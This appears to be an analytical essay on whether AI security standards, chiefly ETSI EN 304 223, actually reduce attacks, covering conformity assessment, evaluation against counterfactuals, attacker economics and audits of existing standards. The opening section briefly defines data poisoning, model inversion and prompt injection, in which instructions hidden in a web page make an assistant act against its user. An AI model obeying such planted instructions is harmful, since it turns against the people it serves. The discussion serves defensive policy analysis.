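# Do AI security standards reduce attacks? Compliance, effectiveness and the evidence for each

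## What AI security standards require and what it means for one to work

An AI security standard is a published document that sets requirements for protecting AI models and systems against attack. These attacks include old ones, such as using a stolen password to copy a company's files, and ones that exist only because of how AI works. For example, an attacker can add corrupted examples to the data a model learns from (data poisoning), infer private training data from a model's answers (model inversion), or hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant will later read, so that the assistant acts against its user (prompt injection). A standard requires controls, which are individual protective measures such as restricting access, patching software, or limiting how often a customer can query a model.

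Organisations adopt standards for reasons besides protection. A customer's contract may require one, a public tender may mention one, and some standards carry legal weight in the European Union. Compliance means meeting a standard's requirements as written, and an assessor can establish it by checking the organisation against the standard. Whether attackers then succeed less often, or need more resources for each success, depends on what attackers do, so someone has to measure that separately.

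### Who writes a standard and who approves it

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) wrote the AI security standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI is one of three European standards bodies that the European Union recognises, alongside CEN and Cenelec (European Union, 2012). It is a non-profit with over 900 members in more than 60 countries, including companies, universities and public authorities (ETSI, 2026).

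ETSI's members decide what to standardise, and at least four must back a proposal before work starts, according to its *Standards making process*. A technical committee of members' representatives then drafts the text by consensus, which in standards work means no sustained opposition rather than unanimity. A Technical Specification (TS) needs only the committee's approval before the secretariat tidies the text and publishes it. A European Standard (EN) needs the agreement of national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution in the UK. Each country consults at home and casts one vote, weighted by an agreed formula, and the draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast favour it.

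The consultation and vote together last 90 days. If the committee makes minor changes to the text in response to technical comments, the countries hold a second vote, which lasts 60 days. ETSI lets a few European organisations that represent groups such as consumers and small businesses comment on a draft, but not vote.

ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023), written for the national organisations, says the purpose of the consultation is to "evaluate the likely acceptance of an EN". Acceptance is worth checking before thirty-odd countries adopt a standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard stops attacks. Committee members may know very well which controls give attackers trouble, and their judgement is some evidence, but no step in the procedure requires anyone to test that judgement.

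### From a UK code to a European Standard

EN 304 223 began in the British government, as Hall, an official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. The department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, based on guidelines for secure AI development that the NCSC had co-written with the American cyber agency CISA. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the code and the guidelines had already drawn comments from hundreds of organisations and government departments in over 20 countries.

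ETSI's committee for securing AI turned this material into TS 104 223, which ETSI (2025) published in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* described 13 principles broken down into 72 trackable items. The upgrade to a European Standard kept the title and both numbers. ETSI sent a draft to the national organisations on 8 September 2025, and the vote closed on 8 December, which ETSI gives as the date of adoption. ETSI published the standard that month and announced it on 14 January 2026. There was no time for a second 60-day vote, so the national organisations appear to have adopted substantially the same text they received in September.

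One earlier change does affect compliance. The April specification listed 21 outside documents as normative references, which ETSI defines as necessary for applying the text. They included ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security management, and Google's quick guide to its own security framework. The European Standard made all 21 informative references, which may help the reader but are not required for conformity. This makes conformity easier to assess, because assessors no longer have to work out what complying with a document like Google's guide would mean. It also makes the standard less demanding, at least on paper, since an organisation can now comply without meeting ISO/IEC 27001.

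National organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard in their own countries and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia's organisation, SIST (2026), had published it by early January. Publication makes the standard available under a national label but does not show that any developer follows it.

### What an assessor can check

Conformity assessment is the check that an organisation or product meets the requirements, and its rigour varies. In a self-assessment, the organisation compares its own practice with the text and signs the result. In an audit, an examiner from the organisation itself, a customer or an independent firm looks at evidence such as records, system settings and interviews, usually a sample of each. Certification is an assessor's written statement that an organisation or product complies. A certificate gives outsiders something to rely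 on, but they cannot tell from the word "certification" alone how thorough the assessment was. Some certificates are based on a questionnaire that the assessor reviews, and others on days of technical testing.

EN 304 223 does not require anyone to use any of these routes. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against the provisions. Hall describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements".

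Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that whatever they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". An assessor could ask for a list of released models and applications, with a test report for each, and check that every report predates the release. A missing report would be a clear failure, so this check would catch a company that releases models without testing them at all.

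Two developers could both meet provision 5.2.5-1 with very different tests. The first might run a static test, which uses a fixed set of known attacks, with 500 prompts from a public collection, all of them a year old. The second might hire specialists for three weeks, show them how the defences work, and ask them to design attacks around those defences (adaptive attacks). Both would have a dated report. The second developer would still meet the provision if the specialists got through in 40 of 100 attempts and it released the system anyway. Another provision would require it to tell the companies running the system about threats it could not resolve, but the standard sets no attack success rate that would block a release. The standard also recommends independent testers but does not require them.

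ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Of the document's 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". The principle on monitoring requires the organisation that runs an AI system to log system and user actions, but only recommends analysing the logs to detect anomalies and breaches. An operator can therefore meet every binding requirement of that principle without analysing its logs.

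Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to requiring a result. It requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failure. If this is read literally, no developer could guarantee it for a current system that accepts open-ended text. The provision also doesn't specify an attack, an attacker budget or a tolerable failure rate, so an assessor has to supply these or, more likely, accept design documents instead. ETSI concedes elsewhere in the text that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after operators apply controls. It also allows operators to weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk, so two compliant operators may have quite different protections.

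There are decent reasons to write a standard this way. ETSI's implementation guide covers a hospital chatbot, a fraud-detection system and a law firm's research tool, and no single failure rate would suit all three. A list of named attacks would also date quickly, whereas a duty to test still applies when the attacks change. The drawback is that the assessor passes both the developer with the stale prompts and the one with the three-week exercise, so anyone who later compares attack rates between compliant and non-compliant firms will count both as compliant.

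### American drafts, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes guidelines and takes part in standards bodies, does the main work on AI security standards. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), released as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. It follows the structure of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts its advice by "outcomes". These are states of the organisation, such as having an up-to-date inventory of its hardware, so a company can achieve all of them without anyone knowing whether it suffers fewer breaches.

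The public comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft that year. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the themes participants raised in January, a reasonable concern given how fast AI changes. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. The project page, now headed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

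The new heading follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Because of the same order, a second NIST project, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October 2026. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. So far the project page offers a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive-model overlay from January 2026. Neither the profile nor the overlays are finished, so organisations cannot yet comply with a final version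 of either, and nobody can measure the effects.

The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, in December 2023, and organisations can now be certified against it. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct what the audits find. Security is one of several concerns it covers. A certificate therefore covers how an organisation manages its AI work within a stated scope, and doesn't measure how well a particular model resists attacks.

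Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and European standards are supposed to spell out what that means. The European Commission formally requests a standard, and a standards body writes it. Once the Commission cites the text in the Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the law. A joint committee of CEN and Cenelec, JTC 21, is responsible for writing the standards for the AI Act. In May 2026 ETSI still described the committee's standards as ones that "will underpin" the Act.

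EN 304 223 was developed through ETSI's route for proposals from its own members. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation for the standard in its catalogue. ETSI describes it as aligned with the AI Act and intended to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, which is a weaker claim than harmonisation. Based on these sources, a company that complies with EN 304 223 gains useful evidence but no presumption that it satisfies Article 15.

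### Lane's chain and the missing comparison

NIST commissioned a report on how to tell whether AI standards have any effect, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, takes her method from the evaluation of social and medical programmes, where researchers have used it for decades. NIST published her work as a contractor report, which does not necessarily reflect the agency's position.

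She describes a chain with five links. *Inputs* are the experts' time, earlier research and existing guidelines that a committee starts with. *Activities* are the drafting, commenting and voting. *Outputs* are the published standards. *Outcomes* begin with adoption, and *goals* are the results people originally wanted. For EN 304 223, the inputs include the UK code, the activities include the ballot of autumn 2025, and the output is a 16-page document. A standards body controls these first three links and can document them fully. Lane argues that counting them does not measure impact, because a standard has value only through what its adopters do.

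Her own list of goals includes innovation, lower costs and trustworthy AI, and her worked examples concern matching records across databases. Putting "fewer or costlier attacks" in the last link is an easy adaptation of her approach. She writes that the approach "has not been applied to AI standards or to standards more generally", and that earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals is scarce and mostly descriptive. This gap applies equally to security. Yet she also asserts that standards developed together with their future users "inevitably increase innovation", which is the kind of claim her method is meant to test.

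The method depends on the counterfactual, the outcome that would have occurred without the standard. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it from a comparison group. Lane illustrates this with four labeled outcomes. A is the outcome for adopters one year after the standard arrives, and B is the outcome in the base year. C and D are two possible outcomes for a comparison group without the standard after the same year.

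Invented figures make the stakes plain. Suppose that in the base year both groups suffer 20 successful attacks per 100 companies (B = 20), and that a year later the adopters suffer 15 (A = 15). A press release would announce that the standard cut attacks by a quarter. What the standard did depends on the companies that never adopted it:

| Comparison group after one year | Before and after (A − B) | Estimated effect of the standard |
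|---|---|---|
| Rises to 26 (C) | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 − 26 = −11 |
| Stays at 20 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| Falls to 12 (D) | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 − 12 = +3 |

The middle column is the same in every row. In the first row, a new attack tool may have begun to circulate, and the standard did more than twice as much good as the simple comparison suggests. In the last row, something else protected everybody, such as an update from a supplier whose model most companies use, and the adopters did worse than they would have done without the standard.

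The table assumes that both groups started from the same place, and real ones seldom do. AI standards are mostly voluntary, and a company that volunteers may already have a larger security team. A difference of this kind, present before adoption, is a selection effect. Say adopters go from 20 attacks to 15 while the others go from 30 to 24. Comparing the final figures gives the standard credit for 9 fewer attacks. Lane recommends comparing the changes instead:

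$$(15 - 20) - (24 - 30) = -5 + 6 = +1$$

On this calculation, the apparent benefit disappears because the adopters improved slightly less than everyone else. The result holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard, and an evaluator has to justify that assumption.

Some of the general difficulties Lane raises are particularly awkward for security. If a company adopts EN 304 223 in the same year as ISO/IEC 27001 and a new monitoring product, nobody can tell which of them helped. The measure may also stop reflecting what it is meant to represent. A company that starts keeping proper logs will discover intrusions it used to miss, so its recorded attacks can rise while its actual losses fall. Lane allows that some cases will have too few adopters, or too many influences at once, for any full evaluation. She also suggests that the right comparison may be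 a rival standard rather than no standard. That seems right for AI security, where a company that ignores EN 304 223 will often be following another list of controls.

### Adoption, controls and attacks

To learn whether a standard works, an evaluator has to answer three questions: did organisations adopt it, were its controls in place, and did attacks become less frequent or more expensive to carry out? Provision 5.2.2-2 of EN 304 223 shows how much the answers can differ. It requires developers who offer a model to outside customers through an API to apply controls against attacks through that API, such as rate limits. One purpose of a rate limit is to stop a rival from copying the model by collecting its answers in bulk.

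Adoption is the easiest to establish. Lane suggests counting downloads and citations, surveying potential users, and checking companies' published documents against the standard's text. These methods reveal only intentions. A developer can announce that it follows EN 304 223 while half of its interfaces run with no limit.

An assessor with access to the systems can check whether the control is in place by confirming that a limit exists on every interface, that it works, and that nobody has quietly exempted large customers. An audit can do this well, but it is weaker evidence that the control is still in place months later.

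The last question is how much the control hinders an attacker. Suppose that copying the model takes a million answers and the limit allows each account 1,000 a day. A thief would need 1,000 days with one account but only two days with 500. The limit therefore adds the price of 500 accounts to the cost of a two-day attack. That may be a lot if each account requires a verified payment card, or almost nothing if an email address is enough. The assessor's finding is the same in both cases. To measure the difference, somebody has to try the attack or collect data on people who have tried it.

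A process evaluation examines how a scheme is made, adopted and carried out, including whether companies put its controls in place. An impact evaluation examines how much the scheme changed outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. The UK government has commissioned both for Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security controls. Neither kind replaces the other. If attacks on adopters don't fall, the process evaluation can show whether the controls were in place but didn't help, or whether companies bought the certificate without changing their settings. In the first case, the standard needs different requirements.

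## Why compliance might reduce attacks and why it might not

### When an attack pays

A control can make attempts fail more often, or make them so unprofitable that attackers stop trying. A simple model of an attacker who wants money covers both effects. An attack pays when

$$p \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $V$ is what a success is worth to the attacker, and $c$ is the cost of an attempt.

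Suppose a company's customer records are worth £50,000 to a criminal group, and an attempt to steal them costs £2,000 and succeeds 10% of the time. The group can expect £5,000 back for each £2,000 it spends, so the attack is profitable. The company then adopts a standard, and one of the required controls cuts the chance of success to 3%. The expected return falls to £1,500, and the group has no financial reason to continue. A year later somebody sells a tool that automates most of the work, and the cost of an attempt drops to £500. The attack is profitable again, although the control works as well as before and an assessor would find nothing wrong with it.

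At £2,000 per attempt, the attack stops being profitable once the chance of success falls below 4% ($c/V$). At £500, the threshold is 1%. The control raised the attacker's cost per success ($c/p$) from £20,000 to about £66,700, and automation then cut it to about £16,700. Without the control, the automated attack would cost only £5,000 per success. The control therefore still more than triples the attacker's cost, but a comparison of attacks before and after the company complied would not show this, because automation has made a theft cheaper than it was before.

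Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that most internet criminals have limited gains and real costs and must make a profit on average, so security engineers' traditional aim of protecting against every possible attack is the wrong model for most internet crime. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of a bank customer whose dog's name opens the account. A thief could exploit that occasionally, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A weakness like this can go unexploited for years, until finding the names becomes cheap.

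*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls an attack scalable if it costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Targeted attacks take effort for each victim, so the attacker has to look for victims of above-average value. Automation can turn a targeted attack into a scalable one. Some prompt injections are scalable from the start, because an attacker can hide one instruction on a popular web page and reach every assistant that reads it.

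The figures in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study it, writes that the factors behind attackers' economic decisions "remain unclear and, importantly, unquantified". The model also fits criminals seeking money better than it fits spies. If a foreign intelligence service valued a developer's most advanced model at £500 million, a £2,000 attempt would be worth making at a success rate of 0.0004%. No realistic control would deter the service just by raising the cost of an attempt.

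### Attackers who move to another company

An attacker who gives up on one company can try another. For example, attackers might have enough staff for 200 attempts a year against 100 equally valuable companies. If they spread the attempts evenly and 10% succeed, there are 20 successful attacks. Suppose half of the companies then adopt the standard, which lowers the success rate against them to 3%, and attackers leave them alone. The attackers then have 100 attempts to use elsewhere.

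| What attackers do with the 100 attempts | Successes, compliant half | Successes, other half | Total | Estimate from comparing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 10 | 10 | 20 | |
| Aim them all at the other half | 0 | 20 | 20 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Aim 50 at the other half, drop 50 | 0 | 15 | 15 | −10 − 5 = −15 |
| Drop them all | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 − 0 = −10 |

The last column compares changes, as Lane recommends. This method produces its highest estimate, 20 attacks prevented, in the row where the standard prevented none. Attacks in that row moved from adopters to non-adopters, so an evaluator can't use the non-adopters to estimate what would have happened without the standard. The evaluator would have to count attacks across all 100 companies, or find a comparison group that the same attackers would not turn to.

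Attackers will move to the companies that don't comply if only a shortage of staff kept them from attacking those companies more often. They are more likely to quit if those companies have little worth stealing. If all 100 companies complied, attackers would have no non-compliant companies to move to, and at £2,000 per attempt they would stop. A standard that doesn't reduce total attacks at 50% adoption can therefore reduce them greatly at 100%.

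Economists have studied this displacement. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* includes a "weakest target" game, in which attackers hit the least protected player. Hausken (2006) models attackers who switch from one firm to another, and criticises the common assumption that the outside threat is fixed. In the model in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), more attackers are active when firms spend less on security in total, which suggests that widespread compliance could lead some attackers to quit.

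Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan point out in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* that displacement is hard to observe because researchers seldom know what motivates attackers. Most of the models they review concern the opposite effect, in which one company's security protects others, for example by keeping out malware that the company would otherwise pass on to its customers. If this effect is stronger than displacement, non-adopters also benefit from the standard, and comparing them with adopters makes the standard look less useful than it is.

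Attackers can also switch methods while still targeting the same company. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, samczsun writes that testing and auditing in cryptocurrency projects greatly reduced flaws in the code that runs on the blockchain and pushed attackers towards weaknesses elsewhere. This is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits the model, since an attacker who wants a project's money doesn't care which flaw leads to it.

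### Arguments for compliance

The simplest argument for compliance is that it makes companies take basic precautions that many neglect. Laszka and colleagues cite a 2012 report by the Defence Signals Directorate, then Australia's cyber intelligence agency, which found that the top four of the 35 defences it listed stopped more than 85% of attacks. If something similar holds for AI systems, a standard could prevent many attacks by getting a few basic measures adopted everywhere, even if its other provisions did nothing. The argument is weaker for attacks such as prompt injection, because there may be no basic measure that reliably stops them.

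Compliance may also help buyers who want security but can't recognise it. Suppose customers would pay £130 for a secure AI tool and £90 for an insecure one, and the secure tool costs £120 to make. If half the tools on sale are secure and nobody can tell which, customers will offer the average, £110. The maker of the secure tool loses £10 on every sale and leaves the market, and the price falls to £90. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. A certificate would let makers of secure tools charge £130, but only if insecure tools couldn't obtain it too, since customers would then still be unable to tell them apart.

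The other main argument concerns liability. Under a negligence rule, an authority decides in advance how much care a company must take, and the company pays for damage only if it took less. Laszka and colleagues report that in several models this rule leads companies to spend the right amount on security. Plain liability can lead them to spend too much, and it requires costly investigations into who caused a loss. *Incentivizing Secure Software Development* (Huang, Biczók and Liu, 2024) examines liability waivers and audits as incentives for software vendors.

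A court can use a standard to define due care, but the definition is only as precise as the standard's text. If it treated EN 304 223's testing requirement as due care, a developer that tested with outdated prompts could argue that it had done its duty.

### Arguments against

Companies have limited security budgets and good commercial reasons to spend them on what an auditor will check. Suppose attackers have two ways into a company, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with an 8% chance. The standard covers only the first, and compliance cuts the chance of success there to 3%. Attackers then switch to the second, so their chance of success falls only from 10% to 8%, and at £2,000 per attempt the attack is still profitable. If the company paid for the control by neglecting the second way in, and the chance of success there rises to 12%, compliance has made the company easier to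 attack. For example, an operator might pay for the logging that EN 304 223 requires by not hiring someone to read the logs.

In *teaching to the test*, an engineer's complaint about compliance schemes, Duggan says that audits don't get organisations to take systems offline and patch critical flaws. Unmitigated Risk's *The Limitations of Audits* says that customers often mistake an audit for continuous monitoring. Both are opinions from experience. Rewarding compliance is also a problem, because a larger insurance discount for good security gives customers more reason to exaggerate, and checking every customer would cost the insurer too much. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) reports that insurers doubted whether customers really followed their stated security policies.

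A certificate may also attract dubious companies, which can gain more from one than honest companies because their customers have more reason to hesitate. In *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) looked for this form of adverse selection among websites that displayed privacy seals. He compared the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used robots to check websites. His sample, described in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, covered more than 500,000 popular sites. According to SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A significant gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

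Edelman (2006) puts some of the blame on how issuers are paid, since they collect a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant. Rabetti and Zhang (2025) study other payment arrangements in audits of smart contracts, the programs that run cryptocurrency services. Some of these auditors charge a fixed fee, and others are paid according to the vulnerabilities they find.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every certified site had to change something first. This is compatible with Edelman's result, because a site can improve to earn a seal and still be worse than the average site without one. TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal information, so a site could meet its rules and still have other faults. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, though the comparison doesn't depend on his own ratings.

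His study shows who obtained the seal but doesn't estimate the seal's effect on them. It applies only partly to AI security, because a dishonest website profits from misleading its visitors, whereas a company with poor security is usually a victim itself. An AI vendor with weak security might still badly want a certificate if it keeps failing customers' security reviews. But a well-run vendor can get one more cheaply because it has already done most of the work. Selection could therefore make a standard look more or less effective than it is, and evaluators can't assume either.

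Finally, if everyone installs the same control, attackers need to defeat it only once. Laszka and colleagues describe this problem with dominant software suppliers, whose products attract attackers because a single flaw opens so many systems. In the earlier example, suppose an attacker could spend £40,000 developing a bypass that restores the 10% chance of success. Each attempt would then earn £3,000 on average. The bypass would not be worth developing for one attempt on one company, but it would pay for itself after 14 companies. Researchers can let attackers adapt to a defence and measure how easily they find such bypasses. EN 304 223 reduces the danger by letting companies choose their own measures, though many may still buy the same security product or build on the same model.

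### Böhme's model of security audits

An audit can also affect what other companies do. *Security Audits Revisited* (Böhme, 2012) analyses companies whose risks depend on each other, for instance because an intruder can get into one through its connection to another. The simplified example below uses invented numbers to show the paper's main idea.

Suppose two connected companies would each lose £100,000 in a breach. Without protection, each has a 40% chance of a direct breach. If its partner is unprotected, each also has a 30% chance of a breach through the partner, which its own protection doesn't stop. A company that protects itself pays for the protection and still has an expected loss of £30,000 if its partner is unprotected. A company that doesn't protect itself has an expected loss of £40,000 if its partner is protected and £58,000 if not.

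If protection costs £30,000, each company is better off buying it when the other has it (a total cost of £30,000 with protection, against £40,000 without), but not when the other doesn't (£60,000 with, against £58,000 without). The two can therefore get stuck without protection, losing £58,000 each, when buying it together would cost them £30,000 each. Auditing one of them is enough to fix this, because the other can see that protection has become worthwhile and buy it too.

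At a price of £45,000, neither company wants to buy protection, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both bought it. One audit no longer helps, so they need an agreement that each will buy protection provided an audit shows the other has too. At £60,000, both are better off without protection, and a rule forcing them to pass an audit would waste their money.

In Böhme's model, companies choose how much to spend on security. The results depend on how strongly their risks are linked (interdependence) and how much risk a given amount of spending removes (productivity). Laszka and colleagues summarise the cases. The model is in equilibrium when no company would gain by changing only its own spending.

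| Interdependence | Productivity | Without audits | What audits can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Companies already spend the best amount for the group | Nothing, as there is no coordination problem |
| Low | Any | Companies always spend up to some level | Audits below that level do nothing; thorough audits of both sides help |
| High | High | Three equilibria, one of them with no spending | A demanding enough audit of one side moves everyone to the best equilibrium; thorough audits of both sides improve on it |
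| High | Low | Nobody spends | Audits of both sides may help; one-sided audits do less, and sometimes nothing |
| Very high | Very low | Nobody spends, which is best for the group | Nothing useful; compulsory audits with penalties do harm |

The low-interdependence case suggests a risk for AI standards. If developers already test their models, an audit that accepts any dated test report requires less than they would do anyway. The model gives more reason for optimism about companies that connect their AI agents to one another's systems, provided the controls are cost-effective. However, it covers only one benefit of audits and leaves out how they help buyers recognise secure products. In most models of this type, the threat from attackers is also fixed, so a company's protection counts as a gain for its neighbours even where, in practice, it might divert attackers to them.

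### Which claims about a standard can fail

Supporters of a standard often say its controls are necessary for security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could refute this claim. A breach shows that a system was insecure, but a year without a breach may only mean no attacker has succeeded yet.

Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes in future, and $X$ the set of systems that have a particular control. To call the control necessary is to say that every system in $Y$ is also in $X$:

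$$Y \subset X$$

A counterexample to the claim that a security control is necessary would be a system that lacks the control and will never be breached. Nobody can observe that a system will never be breached, so the claim can't be disproved for any control. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who believes in long passwords can always answer that the account will be breached eventually.

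By contrast, one successful attack on a system with a control refutes the claim that the control is sufficient, $X \subset Y$. New attacks can therefore add controls to a list, but no evidence ever removes one. The lists grow, and nobody can rank the controls on them. Herley mentions the advice to use a different password for every account, which would require a person with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. A committee that revises EN 304 223 will face a milder version of this problem if it wants to shorten the list of 72 provisions.

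A supporter can fall back on the weaker claim that a control improves security. Herley lists three possible replies if a study then finds no difference between companies with and without the control. The control may be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare, say one user in a million each year, that only a study of millions of people over several years could detect a benefit. Any of these may be true, but if supporters can use them to explain away every disappointing result, the weaker claim can't be refuted either. Herley's solution is to state in advance the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference, just as one would test the value of lifeboats by looking only at ships that sank.

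Defining security as meeting the standard doesn't show whether compliance reduces attacks either. An assessor can check whether a system meets a list of goals, but compliant systems are then secure by definition, however often they are attacked.

The logic holds, but it applies to a narrow kind of claim. Herley notes that a time limit makes a prediction testable. "Any company that doesn't analyse its AI logs will suffer a breach within two years" could turn out false, and probably would. A commenter on Schneier's post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a matter of degree. Evidence is also a matter of degree. If 5,000 companies with a control and 5,000 similar ones without it suffered equally many breaches over five years, while attackers regularly tried the route the control is meant to block, the lifeboat reply would still be logically possible, but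 a committee would have good reason to drop the control.

Herley also accepts favourable results too readily when he says that better outcomes among those who use a measure establish that it improves security. The users may have had bigger security teams to begin with, or attackers may have switched to targets that don't use it.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. This method suits claims that a set of controls is sufficient, because each new attack shows what to repair. However, the method gives no reason to remove a control that never mattered, so it does not answer Herley's main complaint.

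Evidence could refute several useful claims about a standard. Read literally, EN 304 223's requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks implies that compliance is enough to stop them, and one successful attack on a system that an assessor had passed would refute that. Another claim is that, over two years, adopters will suffer fewer successful attacks than similar companies facing the same attackers. A large enough study that found equal rates would refute it. If a developer says that its rate limit makes copying a model cost at least £100,000, a tester who copies it for £20,000 disproves this, provided that they agree on how to measure the cost. A claim that the standard reduces attacks across an industry is harder to test, because the count has to include companies that didn't adopt it. No result could count against the statement that organisations should follow a standard because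 it is good practice.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, recommends that whoever runs an audit scheme check its effectiveness against incident reports or independent test results. For EN 304 223, this would mean recording for each incident whether the company complied and which provision, if any, should have prevented the attack.

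## Audits of standards and of the certifiers who apply them

A company can meet every requirement of a standard and still be easy to attack if the standard omits something important or requires the wrong thing. It can also be certified without meeting the standard if the assessor misses its faults. Researchers have looked for both problems without waiting for attacks, by reading standards for weak requirements and by submitting a website with known flaws to companies that certify websites.

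### Three American standards, read line by line

In *Compliance Cautions*, a paper presented in February 2020, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined three security standards that affect most people in the United States. IRS Publication 1075 covers agencies that receive federal tax information, PCI DSS covers every organisation that handles payment-card data, and NERC CIP 007-6 covers companies that run large electricity systems. Merchants that break the PCI DSS rules can face fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and the electricity grid's regulator can fine a company up to $1 million a day.

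The researchers assumed that an organisation followed the text exactly and did nothing more. They then looked for "security concerns", meaning controls or policies that could lead to sub-optimal security if implemented as written. This strict reading has some support in practice, since all four experts who later checked the work had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists.

Six researchers independently read the whole tax standard. When one of them recorded a problem, the others said whether they had also found it and whether they agreed it was a problem. They dropped any problem on which they couldn't all agree. They measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.8 as high. The alpha for the tax standard was 0.815. Four of the six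 then read the grid standard (0.801), and three read the payment-card standard (0.797).

They sorted the concerns by root cause:

| Root cause | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability | Following the text would expose data | The tax standard lets technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker has tampered with it |
| Unenforceable control | Nobody can enforce the control as written | The tax standard's rules on guards and badges also apply to staff who work from home |
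| Under-defined process | The text omits instructions needed for a secure result | The grid standard doesn't require operators to try software patches in a test environment first |
| Ambiguous specification | Readers can reasonably interpret the text differently | The tax standard requires a review after a "significant change" but doesn't define one |

The researchers also rated how likely each concern was to cause trouble and how severe the trouble would be, and they combined the two ratings into a level of risk. They found 148 concerns:

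| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment card | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Stevens and colleagues call the grid standard the strongest of the three, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It has the fewest concerns, but it is by far the shortest. It has 27 concerns per 100 controls, compared with 26 for the tax standard and 5 for the payment-card standard. Neither the total nor the rate ranks the standards well, because a long standard has more text to criticise and a short one may leave whole subjects to other documents.

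### What the experts confirmed

Four experts checked 49 of the concerns. Two were officials at New York City Cyber Command, which oversees security for the city's agencies. One came from a member organisation of the payment-card industry's standards council, and the other had helped to write the grid standards. They confirmed 36 concerns, called 10 plausible and rejected three. Experts confirmed a concern if they had seen the weakness or its consequences in a real organisation, whether or not an attacker had exploited it.

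These figures can't be extended to all 148 concerns, because the researchers gave priority to the serious ones. The experts saw 25 of the 28 concerns rated high or extremely high, but only 24 of the other 120. The results also varied widely between standards. The experts confirmed 17 of 20 concerns for the tax standard and 18 of 20 for the payment-card standard. The grid expert confirmed one of nine, called seven plausible and rejected one.

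Stevens and colleagues treat the confirmations as a lower bound, partly because people who work in compliance have reason to defend the standards. That may be true of someone who helped to write one, but the grid expert also gave a substantive reason for his lower ratings, saying that other documents in the same family cover many of the gaps. If companies must follow the whole family, an audit of one document will exaggerate how exposed they are.

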